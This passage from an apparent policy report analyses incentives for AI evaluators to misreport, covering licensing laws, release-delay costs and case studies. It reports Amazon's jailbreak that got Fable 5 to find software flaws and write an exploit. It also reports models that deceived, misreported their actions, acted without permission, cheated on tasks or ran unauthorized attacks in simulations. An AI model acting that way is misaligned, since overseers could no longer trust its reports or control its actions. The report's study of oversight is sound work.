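The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls its framework voluntary, but designation may still bring an IVO some work. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the law makes an audit that followed a recognized standard relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that expects lawsuits might therefore want an audit on file.

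The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The procedures must take account of misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that reasonably calls an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. These grounds cover far more than proven lying. Irregular lost no known client over its misconfigured tests, but an IVO could lose its designation for that kind of failure. A regulator could therefore raise f, the share of franchise value that an evaluator loses, in cases where clients would stay. But as long as nobody has to hire an IVO, an evaluator that loses its designation may lose only the title.

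AB 1405 goes further by allowing only registered auditors, from January 2029, to sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Removal from the register would shut an auditor out of this market, which hardly exists yet. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier draft, described the register as preparation in case the law later required such audits.

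Registration is also easy to get. An auditor supplies its details, describes its procedures and pays a fee, and the law doesn't provide for testing its competence. A register that admits nearly everyone doesn't make its members scarce, so it adds little to k, the share of income above what the next best use would earn. The fee could make members scarcer by keeping small evaluators out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running the register proposed in an earlier draft at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year.

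The law should make misconduct easier to detect. Auditors must keep their evidence for 10 years, anyone can report misconduct to the agency, and an auditor may not punish employees who do. Before removal, an auditor gets written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, which protects auditors who make honest mistakes.

An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a lenient report and join the developer the following week, and the prospect of a well-paid job reduces what the auditor would lose if the report were discredited.

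The agency handles accounting firms separately, referring their violations to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing powers. These firms could have much more to lose than an AI specialist, because a firm that lost its state licence over an AI audit would also lose its financial audit work. However, the board could choose a much milder penalty.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

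From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, giving evaluators customers that they lack in California. This raises R, the yearly income available to evaluators, and lowers h, the chance that that income stops for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

Much of this income may go to accounting firms. The auditor checks whether a developer has published a safety framework, follows it and meets related duties, such as publishing a report on each new model, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough to prevent a catastrophe. The auditor needs people with expertise in frontier model safety, but can hire them as contractors.

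The Act doesn't define the "financial interest" that disqualifies an auditor. Epoch AI's shares would presumably stop it from auditing any company it partly owns. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is a less clear case.

No one licenses the auditors, and the fines apply to developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor that misreports therefore risks only its reputation and any penalties under other laws. Developers have some reason to avoid a discredited auditor, because the state can fine a developer that fails to have an independent audit done, and a court might decide that a sham audit doesn't count.

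### The licence in the FRONTIER Act

Under the federal bill, an IVO would continuously assess whether a developer's safety framework, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not withhold a report from officials. A developer that refused the IVO timely access to records, staff or systems would face fines of up to $1 million a day. This is close to the guarantee that METR lacks, but the developer could still hire a different IVO. The bill sets no minimum term for an engagement, although the regulations might.

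The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would grant the licences, and would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that it had misled the department about its methods, lost its independence or failed in its duties. One of those duties is not to make knowing misrepresentations. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

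The rule about unsafe models doesn't require dishonesty or even carelessness, so an IVO could lose its licence through bad luck. A penalty that also falls on honest evaluators is a weaker deterrent. But the exception encourages disclosure, because an IVO that is unsure whether a weakness is serious protects itself by reporting it. The likely drawback is long reports that list every conceivable problem and leave officials to work out which ones matter.

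An IVO would have little to lose in law except its licence. The bill's fines apply to developers. If an assessed model caused a catastrophe, people could sue the IVO only over death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An evaluator worth $30 million could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster anyway, and few evaluators would enter the business if they faced such claims, so this immunity is less generous than it looks. Another defense of it is Rothenberg's model, in which legal damages can backfire.

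Some evaluators would gain little from the new demand. METR takes no payment for assessing frontier models, so its income would not rise unless it changed that rule. If it worked as a subcontractor, the bill would require it to meet an IVO's obligations for its part of the work, but the IVO that hired it would remain responsible for the report, and METR would have no licence of its own to lose.

### What revocation adds to the bond

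The invented evaluator from earlier shows which of these changes matter. Let s be the largest developer's share of the evaluator's franchise value, and q the chance that this developer leaves after an unwelcome finding. The expected cost of publishing, a, is then q · s · V, and honesty pays if

(p · f − q · s) · V ≥ g

All the numbers in the table are invented. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it, and p, the chance of exposure, stays at 0.2. The last column gives the largest gain from misreporting, g, that the evaluator would turn down.

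| Change | V | Bond | a | Largest g resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: R is $20 million, k 0.3, h 0.15, f 0.5, s 0.4 and q 0.25 | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million | $0 |
| Developers must buy: R rises to $30 million and h falls to 0.10 | $60 million | $6 million | $6 million | $0 |
| Few hold a licence: k rises to 0.4 | $80 million | $8 million | $8 million | $0 |
| A regulator can revoke it: f rises to 0.9 | $80 million | $14.4 million | $8 million | $6.4 million |
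| One developer supplies more of the work: s rises to 0.6 | $80 million | $14.4 million | $12 million | $2.4 million |
| A regulator assigns evaluators to developers: q falls to 0.05 | $80 million | $14.4 million | $2.4 million | $12 million |

When evaluations are compulsory and licences are scarce, the evaluator's franchise value rises from $30 million to $80 million. This doesn't make the evaluator harder to tempt, because what it would lose if discredited grows along with what it would lose by publishing a finding the developer dislikes. The threat of revocation raises the first loss without raising the second, because the regulator can take away the licence, while the developer can withdraw only its own business.

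Letting the developer choose its evaluator then cancels most of the benefit. The law may require it to spend money on evaluations, but it can hire a different evaluator next year. If one developer supplied three-quarters of the franchise value, q · s would exceed p · f, and a more valuable licence would make misreporting more attractive. This is a real danger under the federal bill, because few companies meet its thresholds and the Under Secretary may raise them but not lower them. The developer would lose most of this leverage if a regulator assigned the evaluators, or if trustees assigned them and paid them from the kind of pooled fund that Anthropic says it prefers in the long term.

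The value of 0.9 for f assumes that the regulator would revoke the licence. Scarcity makes a licence valuable, but it also makes revocation harder. If only three organizations held a licence, revoking one could leave a developer with no other IVO free to take it on, so the developer would lobby against revocation, just as Irregular's clients had reasons to stand by the firm. If the regulator revoked the licence in only half of the exposed cases, and the evaluator lost a tenth of its value in the rest, f would average 0.5 again. The bond would fall to $8 million, below the $12 million cost of publishing in the fifth row.

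A licence can influence evaluators before they hold one. Franchise value includes expected income, so an organization that hopes for a licence in 2028 has a reason to protect its record now. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If evaluators believe her, more of them will have this reason.

### Whether licensed evaluators would compete on leniency

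Fathom, an advocacy group, helped draft the federal licensing provision, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source of the California bill. Fathom argues that without government oversight, evaluators would drift toward approving whatever their clients submit. It proposes adding a regulator while keeping competition among evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

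A developer that must buy an assessment may mostly want to pass, so if two IVOs both satisfy the regulator, it has an incentive to hire the more lenient one. Competition for clients therefore pushes IVOs down toward the minimum standard set by the licence. Oversight then works only if that minimum is high and the regulator can tell when an IVO has fallen below it.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether the law should set standards first. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law, because good practice will change. But each applicant would propose its own tests, and a regulator comparing two sets might struggle to tell whether an IVO is lenient or just uses different methods.

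The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, raised a similar concern about AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, it told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a register without them would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The chamber has an interest in avoiding compulsory audits. The final law is more specific than that draft, but it still requires auditors to follow recognized standards only where suitable ones exist. At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants who audit financial statements. Those accountants have detailed common standards and can lose their licences, but Kedia and colleagues found that the SEC seldom charges even them over misstated accounts.

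Fathom responds to the worry about standards by saying that the federal bill holds developers and verifiers to a single public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. But the bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An IVO that wanted to please a client could put a high value on the benefits, and nobody could easily prove it wrong.

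The bill's best protection against leniency is probably the Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. A repeat test can expose a falsely reassuring finding before anyone gets hurt. If such checks raised p from 0.2 to 0.3 in the fifth row of the example, the bond would grow from $14.4 million to $21.6 million. However, the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the checking, and an IVO is unlikely to refute its own findings.

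All of this depends on officials who want accurate reports. An earlier federal draft, described by Cybersecurity Dive, gave the job of certifying evaluators to CAISI, which has had a rapid turnover of directors. The current bill gives it to an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary. That official could delay the whole scheme, because no developer has to hire an IVO until a year after the first licence goes to one with room for a client. States would have trouble filling the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors.

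Officials could also revoke an honest evaluator's licence. Obsolete methods are grounds for revocation, and an administration keen to protect American AI companies might use them as a pretext against a strict IVO. If an unwelcome finding carried even a 5 percent chance of revocation, it would add $3.6 million to the expected cost of publishing in the example. That is more than the $2.4 million margin in favor of honesty in the fifth row, where the developer still chooses its evaluator.

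## What a release decision is worth

A developer has more reason to sway its evaluator when a report could affect a release decision, meaning its choice to deploy, delay, restrict or shelve a model. A damaging report may hold a model back and cost the developer revenue. The evaluator may gain something by softening that report, and only this gain counts as g in its calculation. The cost of delay limits g indirectly, because a developer would not pay more to avoid a delay than the delay would cost. If the model is released and does harm, the public bears the loss, which affects the evaluator only to the extent that the evaluator cares about the public or expects blame.

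### The price of two weeks

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to work with because it had to publish accounts before its stock-market listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* gives revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The Tech Portal reports almost $17 billion for the third quarter. American listing rules require audits of annual accounts but not half-year or quarterly ones, so the 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited.

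The run rate, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, is unaudited too. Anthropic's was $81 billion on October 31, up $10 billion in a month, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

A developer with an annual revenue run rate of $70 billion takes in about $2.7 billion every two weeks. If a tenth of its revenue depended on a new model, a two-week delay would defer about $270 million in revenue or cost the developer that amount. The table shows the effect of different revenue shares and delay lengths.

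| Share of revenue that depends on the new model | Two weeks | 18 days | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $54 million | $69 million | $350 million |
| 10 percent | $270 million | $345 million | $1.75 billion |
| 30 percent | $805 million | $1.04 billion | $5.25 billion |

At Anthropic's October run rate, every figure would be 16 percent higher.

It is hard to estimate what share of its revenue a developer would lose by not releasing a model. Customers who can't get a new model mostly keep using the old one. According to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its older Opus models. A customer who went back to Opus and generated the same amount of text would still pay half as much. But a developer whose models fall behind can lose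 customers to rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with its competitors'. Its revenue still rose by 47 percent that quarter.

The developer's loss also depends on whether the revenue is delayed or lost. If customers spent the $270 million two weeks later, the developer would lose only the interest, about half a million dollars at 5 percent a year. Some would, but a company that used less AI in June won't necessarily make up the difference in July.

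Growth could make the loss much larger. If a two-week delay pushed all of Anthropic's growth back by two weeks and it never caught up, then with its run rate rising by $10 billion a month, its revenue over the next year would be about $4.6 billion lower. That is an upper limit, since it attributes all the growth to one model. A delay would also save little money. Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which comes to about $2.7 billion every two weeks whether or not it has a new model to sell.

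### Effects on the share price

Investors could react more strongly than customers. The Tech Portal valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion at the offering price of $83 a share, counting only shares already issued. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which makes the company worth about $1.3 trillion. A 1 percent fall would cost shareholders $13 billion, nearly 50 times the $270 million.

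It is unclear whether a short delay would move the price that much. The best test so far is the government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, when Anthropic was still private. Malwa, in *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown of Fable*, reported that the price fell for a contract on the trading platform Hyperliquid that let people bet on Anthropic's value. A 3.7 percent drop from the company's last valuation by investors, $965 billion, would be about $36 billion. But only $8.6 million was staked on these contracts, so their price is weak evidence of what large investors thought.

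During the suspension, the forecasting company FutureSearch reran its model of Anthropic's finances. Its central forecast for Anthropic's value after listing did not fall. Its pessimistic forecast, with a one-in-ten chance that Anthropic would be worth less, dropped from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government relented. FutureSearch expected some damage to last because investors had learned that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product. Investors would not have that worry if a developer itself chose to delay a model.

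Ordinary financial news can affect a company's valuation more than a two-week release delay. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week after the company disclosed details of its finances, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. The effect of the delay would be hard to detect among swings that large.

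A company about to sell shares would still care about a small drop in their price. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, so a price 1 percent lower would have cost it $813 million in cash. The temptation to keep a bad finding quiet is probably strongest in the weeks before such a sale.

### Fable 5 and the investor's report

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on June 30 and that Fable 5 came back the next day.

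The government acted on a finding by Amazon's researchers, who had discovered a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials the night before the order, and that at least five other companies called too.

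Amazon was an outsider but hardly independent. It owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic's shares, distributes its models and competes with it. Amazon therefore had reasons both to keep quiet about the jailbreak, as a shareholder, and to speak up, as a competitor.

More independent testers had already examined the same safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI, the US government, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

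Amazon's narrower finding didn't contradict that result. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including two from rivals, and reported that these models could find the same weaknesses without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access. Either way, one narrow adverse finding outweighed reassuring results from several evaluators.

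CAISI, a government evaluator, played a part in getting the model back. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, their good opinion alone might not have been enough to get the order lifted.

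The order probably cost Anthropic a few hundred million dollars at most. Judging by its growth in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue in the second was about $11.5 billion, or roughly $2.3 billion in an average 18 days. If a tenth of that depended on the new models, the loss would be $230 million. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might fear losing "billions in revenue" to a similar order. For Anthropic to lose even $2 billion, almost nine-tenths of its revenue would have had to come from models it had released three days before the order.

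Second-quarter revenue was more than double first-quarter revenue, so growth hid whatever the loss was. Customers also bore some of the loss. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government and called the harm to its business "existential".

### GPT-5.6, held for 13 days

Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported on June 26 that customers would need government clearance to use it. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, by Hashim, reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff that officials would approve customers one at a time. Hashim adds that the decision reportedly came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy, and that there was no defined standard for when a model was safe to release.

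Officials were worried about the model's hacking ability. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). OpenAI set the general release for July 9, which was 13 days after it announced the limited release. If a developer had a $70 billion run rate and a tenth of its revenue depended on the release, a 13-day delay would cost it about $250 million, minus whatever the approved customers spent.

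The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of the model, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. But the release decision depended on the government's tests. The hold was reportedly about hacking, and nothing suggests that METR's finding started or prolonged it. METR was also reassured that OpenAI seemed able to detect such cheating for now, so its finding was not a call to stop the release.

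### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped from inside

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to. It had planned to launch the model in October, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar".

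Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI had also found GPT-6 Astra more likely than earlier models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, but OpenAI had already released that model. No outside evaluator is known to have influenced the decision on GPT-6.1.

OpenAI plans to keep the shelved model's base and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, so the share of revenue at stake may have been closer to 2 percent than 10. At 2 percent of a $70 billion annual run rate, a three-month wait for a replacement would cost about $350 million. OpenAI accepted that kind of loss on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, which shows that a developer's own tests can override its commercial interest.

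Something similar had happened with GPT-6 Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, so OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

### How often outside findings decide

OpenAI's own tests led to two of these four decisions. The government made the other two, one of them after a report from a large investor. No independent charity or company stopped a release.

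Four cases are a small sample, and probably a skewed one, because stopped releases make news and outside findings that lead a developer to repair a safeguard before launch usually don't. OpenAI says that internal and external testers tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra and that it fixed what they found. Nobody seems to have counted, but outside evaluators probably affect how a model is released much more often than whether it is released.

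OpenAI also requires its most advanced models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use them. None of the outside evaluators described so far has a similar power to block a model. A court could change that, because Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June, has asked for an injunction to stop it from deploying new models without external safety verification.

### What could reach the evaluator

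Let D be what a delay would cost the developer, and e the chance that a particular report changes the release decision. The developer would pay at most e · D to avoid the report. If D is $270 million, that maximum is $135 million for a report with a 50% chance of changing the decision, and $5.4 million for one with a 2% chance. Even the lower amount exceeds the hypothetical evaluator's $3 million bond.

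But a developer that buys a favorable report can be caught as well. Let L be what the scandal would cost the developer, and p the chance of exposure. Paying a bribe of B makes sense for the developer only if

e · D > p · L + B

With e at 0.5 and p at 0.2, even a tiny bribe would pay off only if the scandal cost the developer less than $675 million. That is about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. A company caught buying a safety report would surely lose more than that, so bribery looks unprofitable.

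The calculation changes if a delay also threatens the share price. With D at $13 billion, a bribe could pay off unless the scandal cost the developer at least $32.5 billion, or 2.5 percent of its value. Its managers might then be tempted to offer one, particularly if they expected to sell their shares before anyone found out.

A realistic g is much smaller and doesn't involve a bribe. An evaluator might hope for a second contract or an order for its software. If a $1 million contract would gain it 30 percent of the contract's value over its next best option, g is $300,000. That figure is the same whether the delay would cost the developer $50 million or $5 billion, though a larger D gives the developer more reason to offer a contract.

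Other people could profit from an invented danger. A developer's rivals gain when its model is off the market, and they might reward an evaluator that helped keep it off. Nothing suggests that the companies that called officials about Fable 5 made anything up. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, an evaluator's staff could also bet against the stock before publishing a frightening report. A $1 million bet before a 3.7 percent fall would earn $37,000 and leave a record investigators could find.

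### Harm on the scale the law has in mind

California and New York have both written a minimum scale of disaster into law. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model must materially contribute to the harm in one of several specified ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

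The number of deaths and the sum of money are roughly comparable. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at a little over $13 million, so 50 deaths are equivalent to about $650 million. Both the number of deaths and the sum of money are lower limits, and a pandemic started with a model's help could be thousands of times worse.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face probably fell far below these lines. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no estimate of the cost is widely known. The break-in also happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a report on whether to release the model would have come too late to prevent it.

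An evaluator that hides a danger is responsible for only part of the harm that follows, because the developer might have released the model anyway. Suppose a model has a one-in-100 chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $10 million. If an honest report had an even chance of stopping the release, suppressing it would add $5 million to the expected harm. If the report had a one-in-50 chance of stopping the release, suppressing it would add $200,000. The most a developer would pay for silence shrinks in the same proportion.

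Having several evaluators further reduces each one's influence. If four evaluators test a model and each has an independent one-in-two chance of finding a flaw, the chance that the other three all miss a flaw one of them has found is one in eight. A developer that persuaded that one evaluator to stay silent would therefore usually gain nothing. The true chance is probably higher, because real evaluators use similar methods and often work under the same time limits, so they are likely to miss the same flaws.

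Limited influence doesn't necessarily make honesty easier, though. A developer may resent an embarrassing headline even when the release goes ahead, so *a*, the expected loss from publishing an unwelcome finding, need not shrink when *e* does. Readers also have less reason to check a report that won't affect a decision, so they are less likely to catch a false one.

A law or court order that made an outside report decisive would push e close to 1. If a bad report then delayed the release by three months, and a tenth of the developer's $70 billion in annualized revenue depended on the model, the developer would have $1.75 billion at stake in one evaluator's report.

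## The evaluators compared: how large the loss is and how certain

The table roughly estimates what each evaluator would lose over a discredited finding. As in the invented example, it assumes that misreporting has a one-in-five chance of coming to light and that exposure destroys half the franchise value. Each bond is therefore a tenth of V, except for the government institutes and Accenture's high case.

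| Evaluator | Yearly income | Largest source and its share | Length of commitment | Who can end it | V: low, middle, high | Bond: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $14 million to $36 million | Not public | $71 million over an unstated period | Donors | $0, $16 million, $108 million | $0, $1.6 million, $10.8 million |
| Epoch AI | About $11 million, plus paid work | Coefficient Giving, 96 percent of listed gifts | Unstated; recent main grants came 12 to 18 months apart | Coefficient Giving | $0, $6 million, $23 million | $0, $600,000, $2.3 million |
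| Apollo Research | Not public | Not public | Four months for its agreement with OpenAI | Customers and investors | $0, $26 million, $150 million | $0, $2.6 million, $15 million |
| Irregular | "Millions"; $5 million assumed | Developers; shares not public | Not public | Developers | $2.5 million, $7.5 million, $370 million | $250,000, $750,000, $37 million |
| LMArena | About $100 million | Developers; shares not public | Customers pay by use | Developers, or visitors who stop voting | $50 million, $150 million, $1.55 billion | $5 million, $15 million, $155 million |
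| Faculty (Accenture) | $200 million in fees assumed | Anthropic, all of the assumed fees | Five years planned | Anthropic | $0, $154 million, $113 billion | $0, $15 million, $226 million |
| AISI | About $80 million | British government, nearly all | Plans to 2029–30, not firm | Ministers | $667,000, to its director | $133,000, to its director |
| CAISI | $10 million | US government, nearly all | One year | Congress and the White House | $118,000, to its director | $24,000, to its director |

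The zeros reflect the possibility that staff could earn just as much elsewhere. Epoch's middle value assumes that a tenth of its grant income is surplus over what the next best use would bring, and that the income has a 15 percent chance each year of ending anyway. Its high value assumes three-tenths and 10 percent. Apollo's figures are based on Geordie AI, a London start-up with a similar product. For Irregular and LMArena, the low and middle values assume that 10 and 30 percent of revenue is surplus, and the high value is the price investors put on the company minus the new cash they put in. Accenture's high value assumes that a scandal in its evaluation work would destroy 1 percent of the whole company's value. Nobody owns a government institute, so the last two rows estimate the value of a director's job, using the invented premium of $100,000 a year.

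The ranges are so wide that the order of the rows means little. A large bond also doesn't seem to guarantee good conduct. The middle estimate of LMArena's bond is about nine times METR's, but outside researchers found more serious faults in LMArena's scores than anyone has found in METR's.

### METR's bond, step by step

METR's commitments of $71 million, spread over three years, come to about $24 million a year. The assumed surplus over what its people and equipment would earn elsewhere is a tenth of that, or $2.4 million. Dividing this by 0.15, the sum of the 5 percent discount rate and the 10 percent yearly chance of losing the income anyway, gives $16 million. Multiplying by the one-in-five chance of exposure gives $3.2 million, and halving that for a partial loss leaves a bond of $1.6 million, which METR takes in every three and a half weeks.

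The income figure may be too high. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. If it raised only that $15 million a year, the bond would be $1 million.

The next table changes one value at a time and leaves the others at their middle settings.

| Value | Range | METR's bond |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of exposure | 0.05 to 0.5 | $400,000 to $4 million |
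| f, share of V lost | 0.05 to 1 | $160,000 to $3.2 million |
| h, yearly chance that the income ends anyway | 0.30 to 0.05 | $690,000 to $2.4 million |

Doubling p or f doubles the bond. Doubling h from 0.10 to 0.20 cuts it by only 40 percent, because the discount rate stays the same. Because f also has the widest range, it affects the bond most of the three, followed closely by p. The surplus share k matters as much as either, since the bond is zero if k is zero. The bond ranges from about $17,000 if p, f and h all take their least favorable values to $12 million if all three take their most favorable values.

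### What other disgraced organizations lost

No evaluator has yet been proven dishonest, so evidence on f has to come from other fields. The most famous case is Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In January 2002, Andersen disclosed that it had shredded Enron documents, and on March 14 a court unsealed an indictment of the firm for obstructing justice. Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, found that about 95 percent of the clients in his sample stayed with the firm until after the indictment.

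Investors reacted sooner. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002) describes a study of 284 large companies audited by Andersen, which linked a loss in their market value to their choice of auditor. Investors relied on the audits and had lost confidence in them, but nearly all the companies' managers kept paying for them.

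Clients left Andersen quickly after the indictment. By May, 451 of its 2,311 public clients had gone, or 20 percent, according to AccessWDUN's *Andersen audit losses soar to 451 for year*. By the time a jury convicted the firm in June, it had lost more than 720, and its staff had shrunk from 26,000 to about 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Company Fading From Big 5 Picture*. It gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. An estimate of f made in early March 2002, after two months of terrible headlines, would have been about 0.05, but six months later the correct value was 1.

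Andersen's clients could also switch to other auditors. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms*, a study by the US Congress's audit office, found that most moved to one of the four remaining large firms and 13 percent to smaller ones. A developer that dropped METR or Irregular would have far fewer evaluators to choose from.

A Japanese case better shows the effect of reputation without a criminal prosecution. In May 2006, Japan's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest audit firms, for two months over its part in a fraud at the company Kanebo. About a quarter of its clients left. Larger companies were more likely to leave, so the firm probably lost more than a quarter of its fees. Lawsuits posed almost no threat to auditors in Japan, so Skinner and Srinivasan, in *Audit quality and auditor reputation*, could attribute the departures mainly to lost reputation. The firm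 reopened under a new name and closed the next year after a scandal at another client.

Charities risk losing donors rather than clients. In February 2018, *The Times* reported that staff of Oxfam GB, a British aid charity, had paid for sex while working in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, and that Oxfam had not been open about it. Roughly 7,000 regular donors cancelled within weeks, and Oxfam agreed not to bid for new British government money. Its total income still rose slightly, from about £427 million in the year to March 2018 to about £434 million the next year, then fell by around 15 percent to £367 million the year after. Funders had probably signed many of the first year's grants before the scandal, which delayed some of the loss. METR's existing commitments could delay a loss in the same way.

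Of these cases, Moody's, the American credit-rating agency, is the closest to a false reassurance. It gave its highest ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that failed in the financial crisis, and the issuing banks paid for those ratings. Moody's revenue fell 22 percent, from about $2.26 billion in 2007 to $1.76 billion in 2008, and passed its 2007 level in 2011. Nearly all of the 2008 drop came from rating mortgage and other asset-backed securities, a market that had collapsed, so even a rating agency with a perfect record would have lost much of that business.

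Between 2008 and 2010, Moody's took in about $1.2 billion less than if revenue had stayed at its 2007 level, a shortfall of roughly half a year's revenue. Under the assumptions used for METR, franchise value (V) equals nearly seven years of surplus, so a temporary loss of half a year's income is about 8 percent of V. Even if disgrace caused the entire shortfall, then, an organization that survives a few bad years loses little of its value. This estimate leaves out any growth Moody's missed and the $864 million it agreed in 2017 to pay American authorities over its ratings.

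Irregular and LMArena most resemble Moody's, because the companies they test pay them and have few alternatives. Rules that required many investors to use ratings also helped Moody's keep its customers, and compulsory AI evaluations could protect evaluators in the same way. METR resembles Oxfam in its reliance on donors, but it lacks the income Oxfam gets from shops and hundreds of thousands of small donors. One donor's decision could push Epoch's f close to either zero or one. Andersen would become a realistic comparison for any of them only if a prosecutor or licensing body could put them out of business.

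For METR, an f of 0.25 therefore seems more realistic than the 0.5 in the first table. It would cut the middle bond to $800,000.

### Which findings outsiders can check

The chance of exposure, p, varies even more between findings than between evaluators. Results on released models are the easiest to check. Outside researchers could enter models into LMArena's ranking and see the results. METR has open-sourced Hawk, the software it uses to run large evaluations, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026). But on the assumptions used earlier, a full set of tests on one model could cost about $110,000 in tokens at list prices, and few people would spend that to check someone else's number. Epoch's FrontierMath problems are mostly secret, so outsiders can test the same models but not on most of the same questions.

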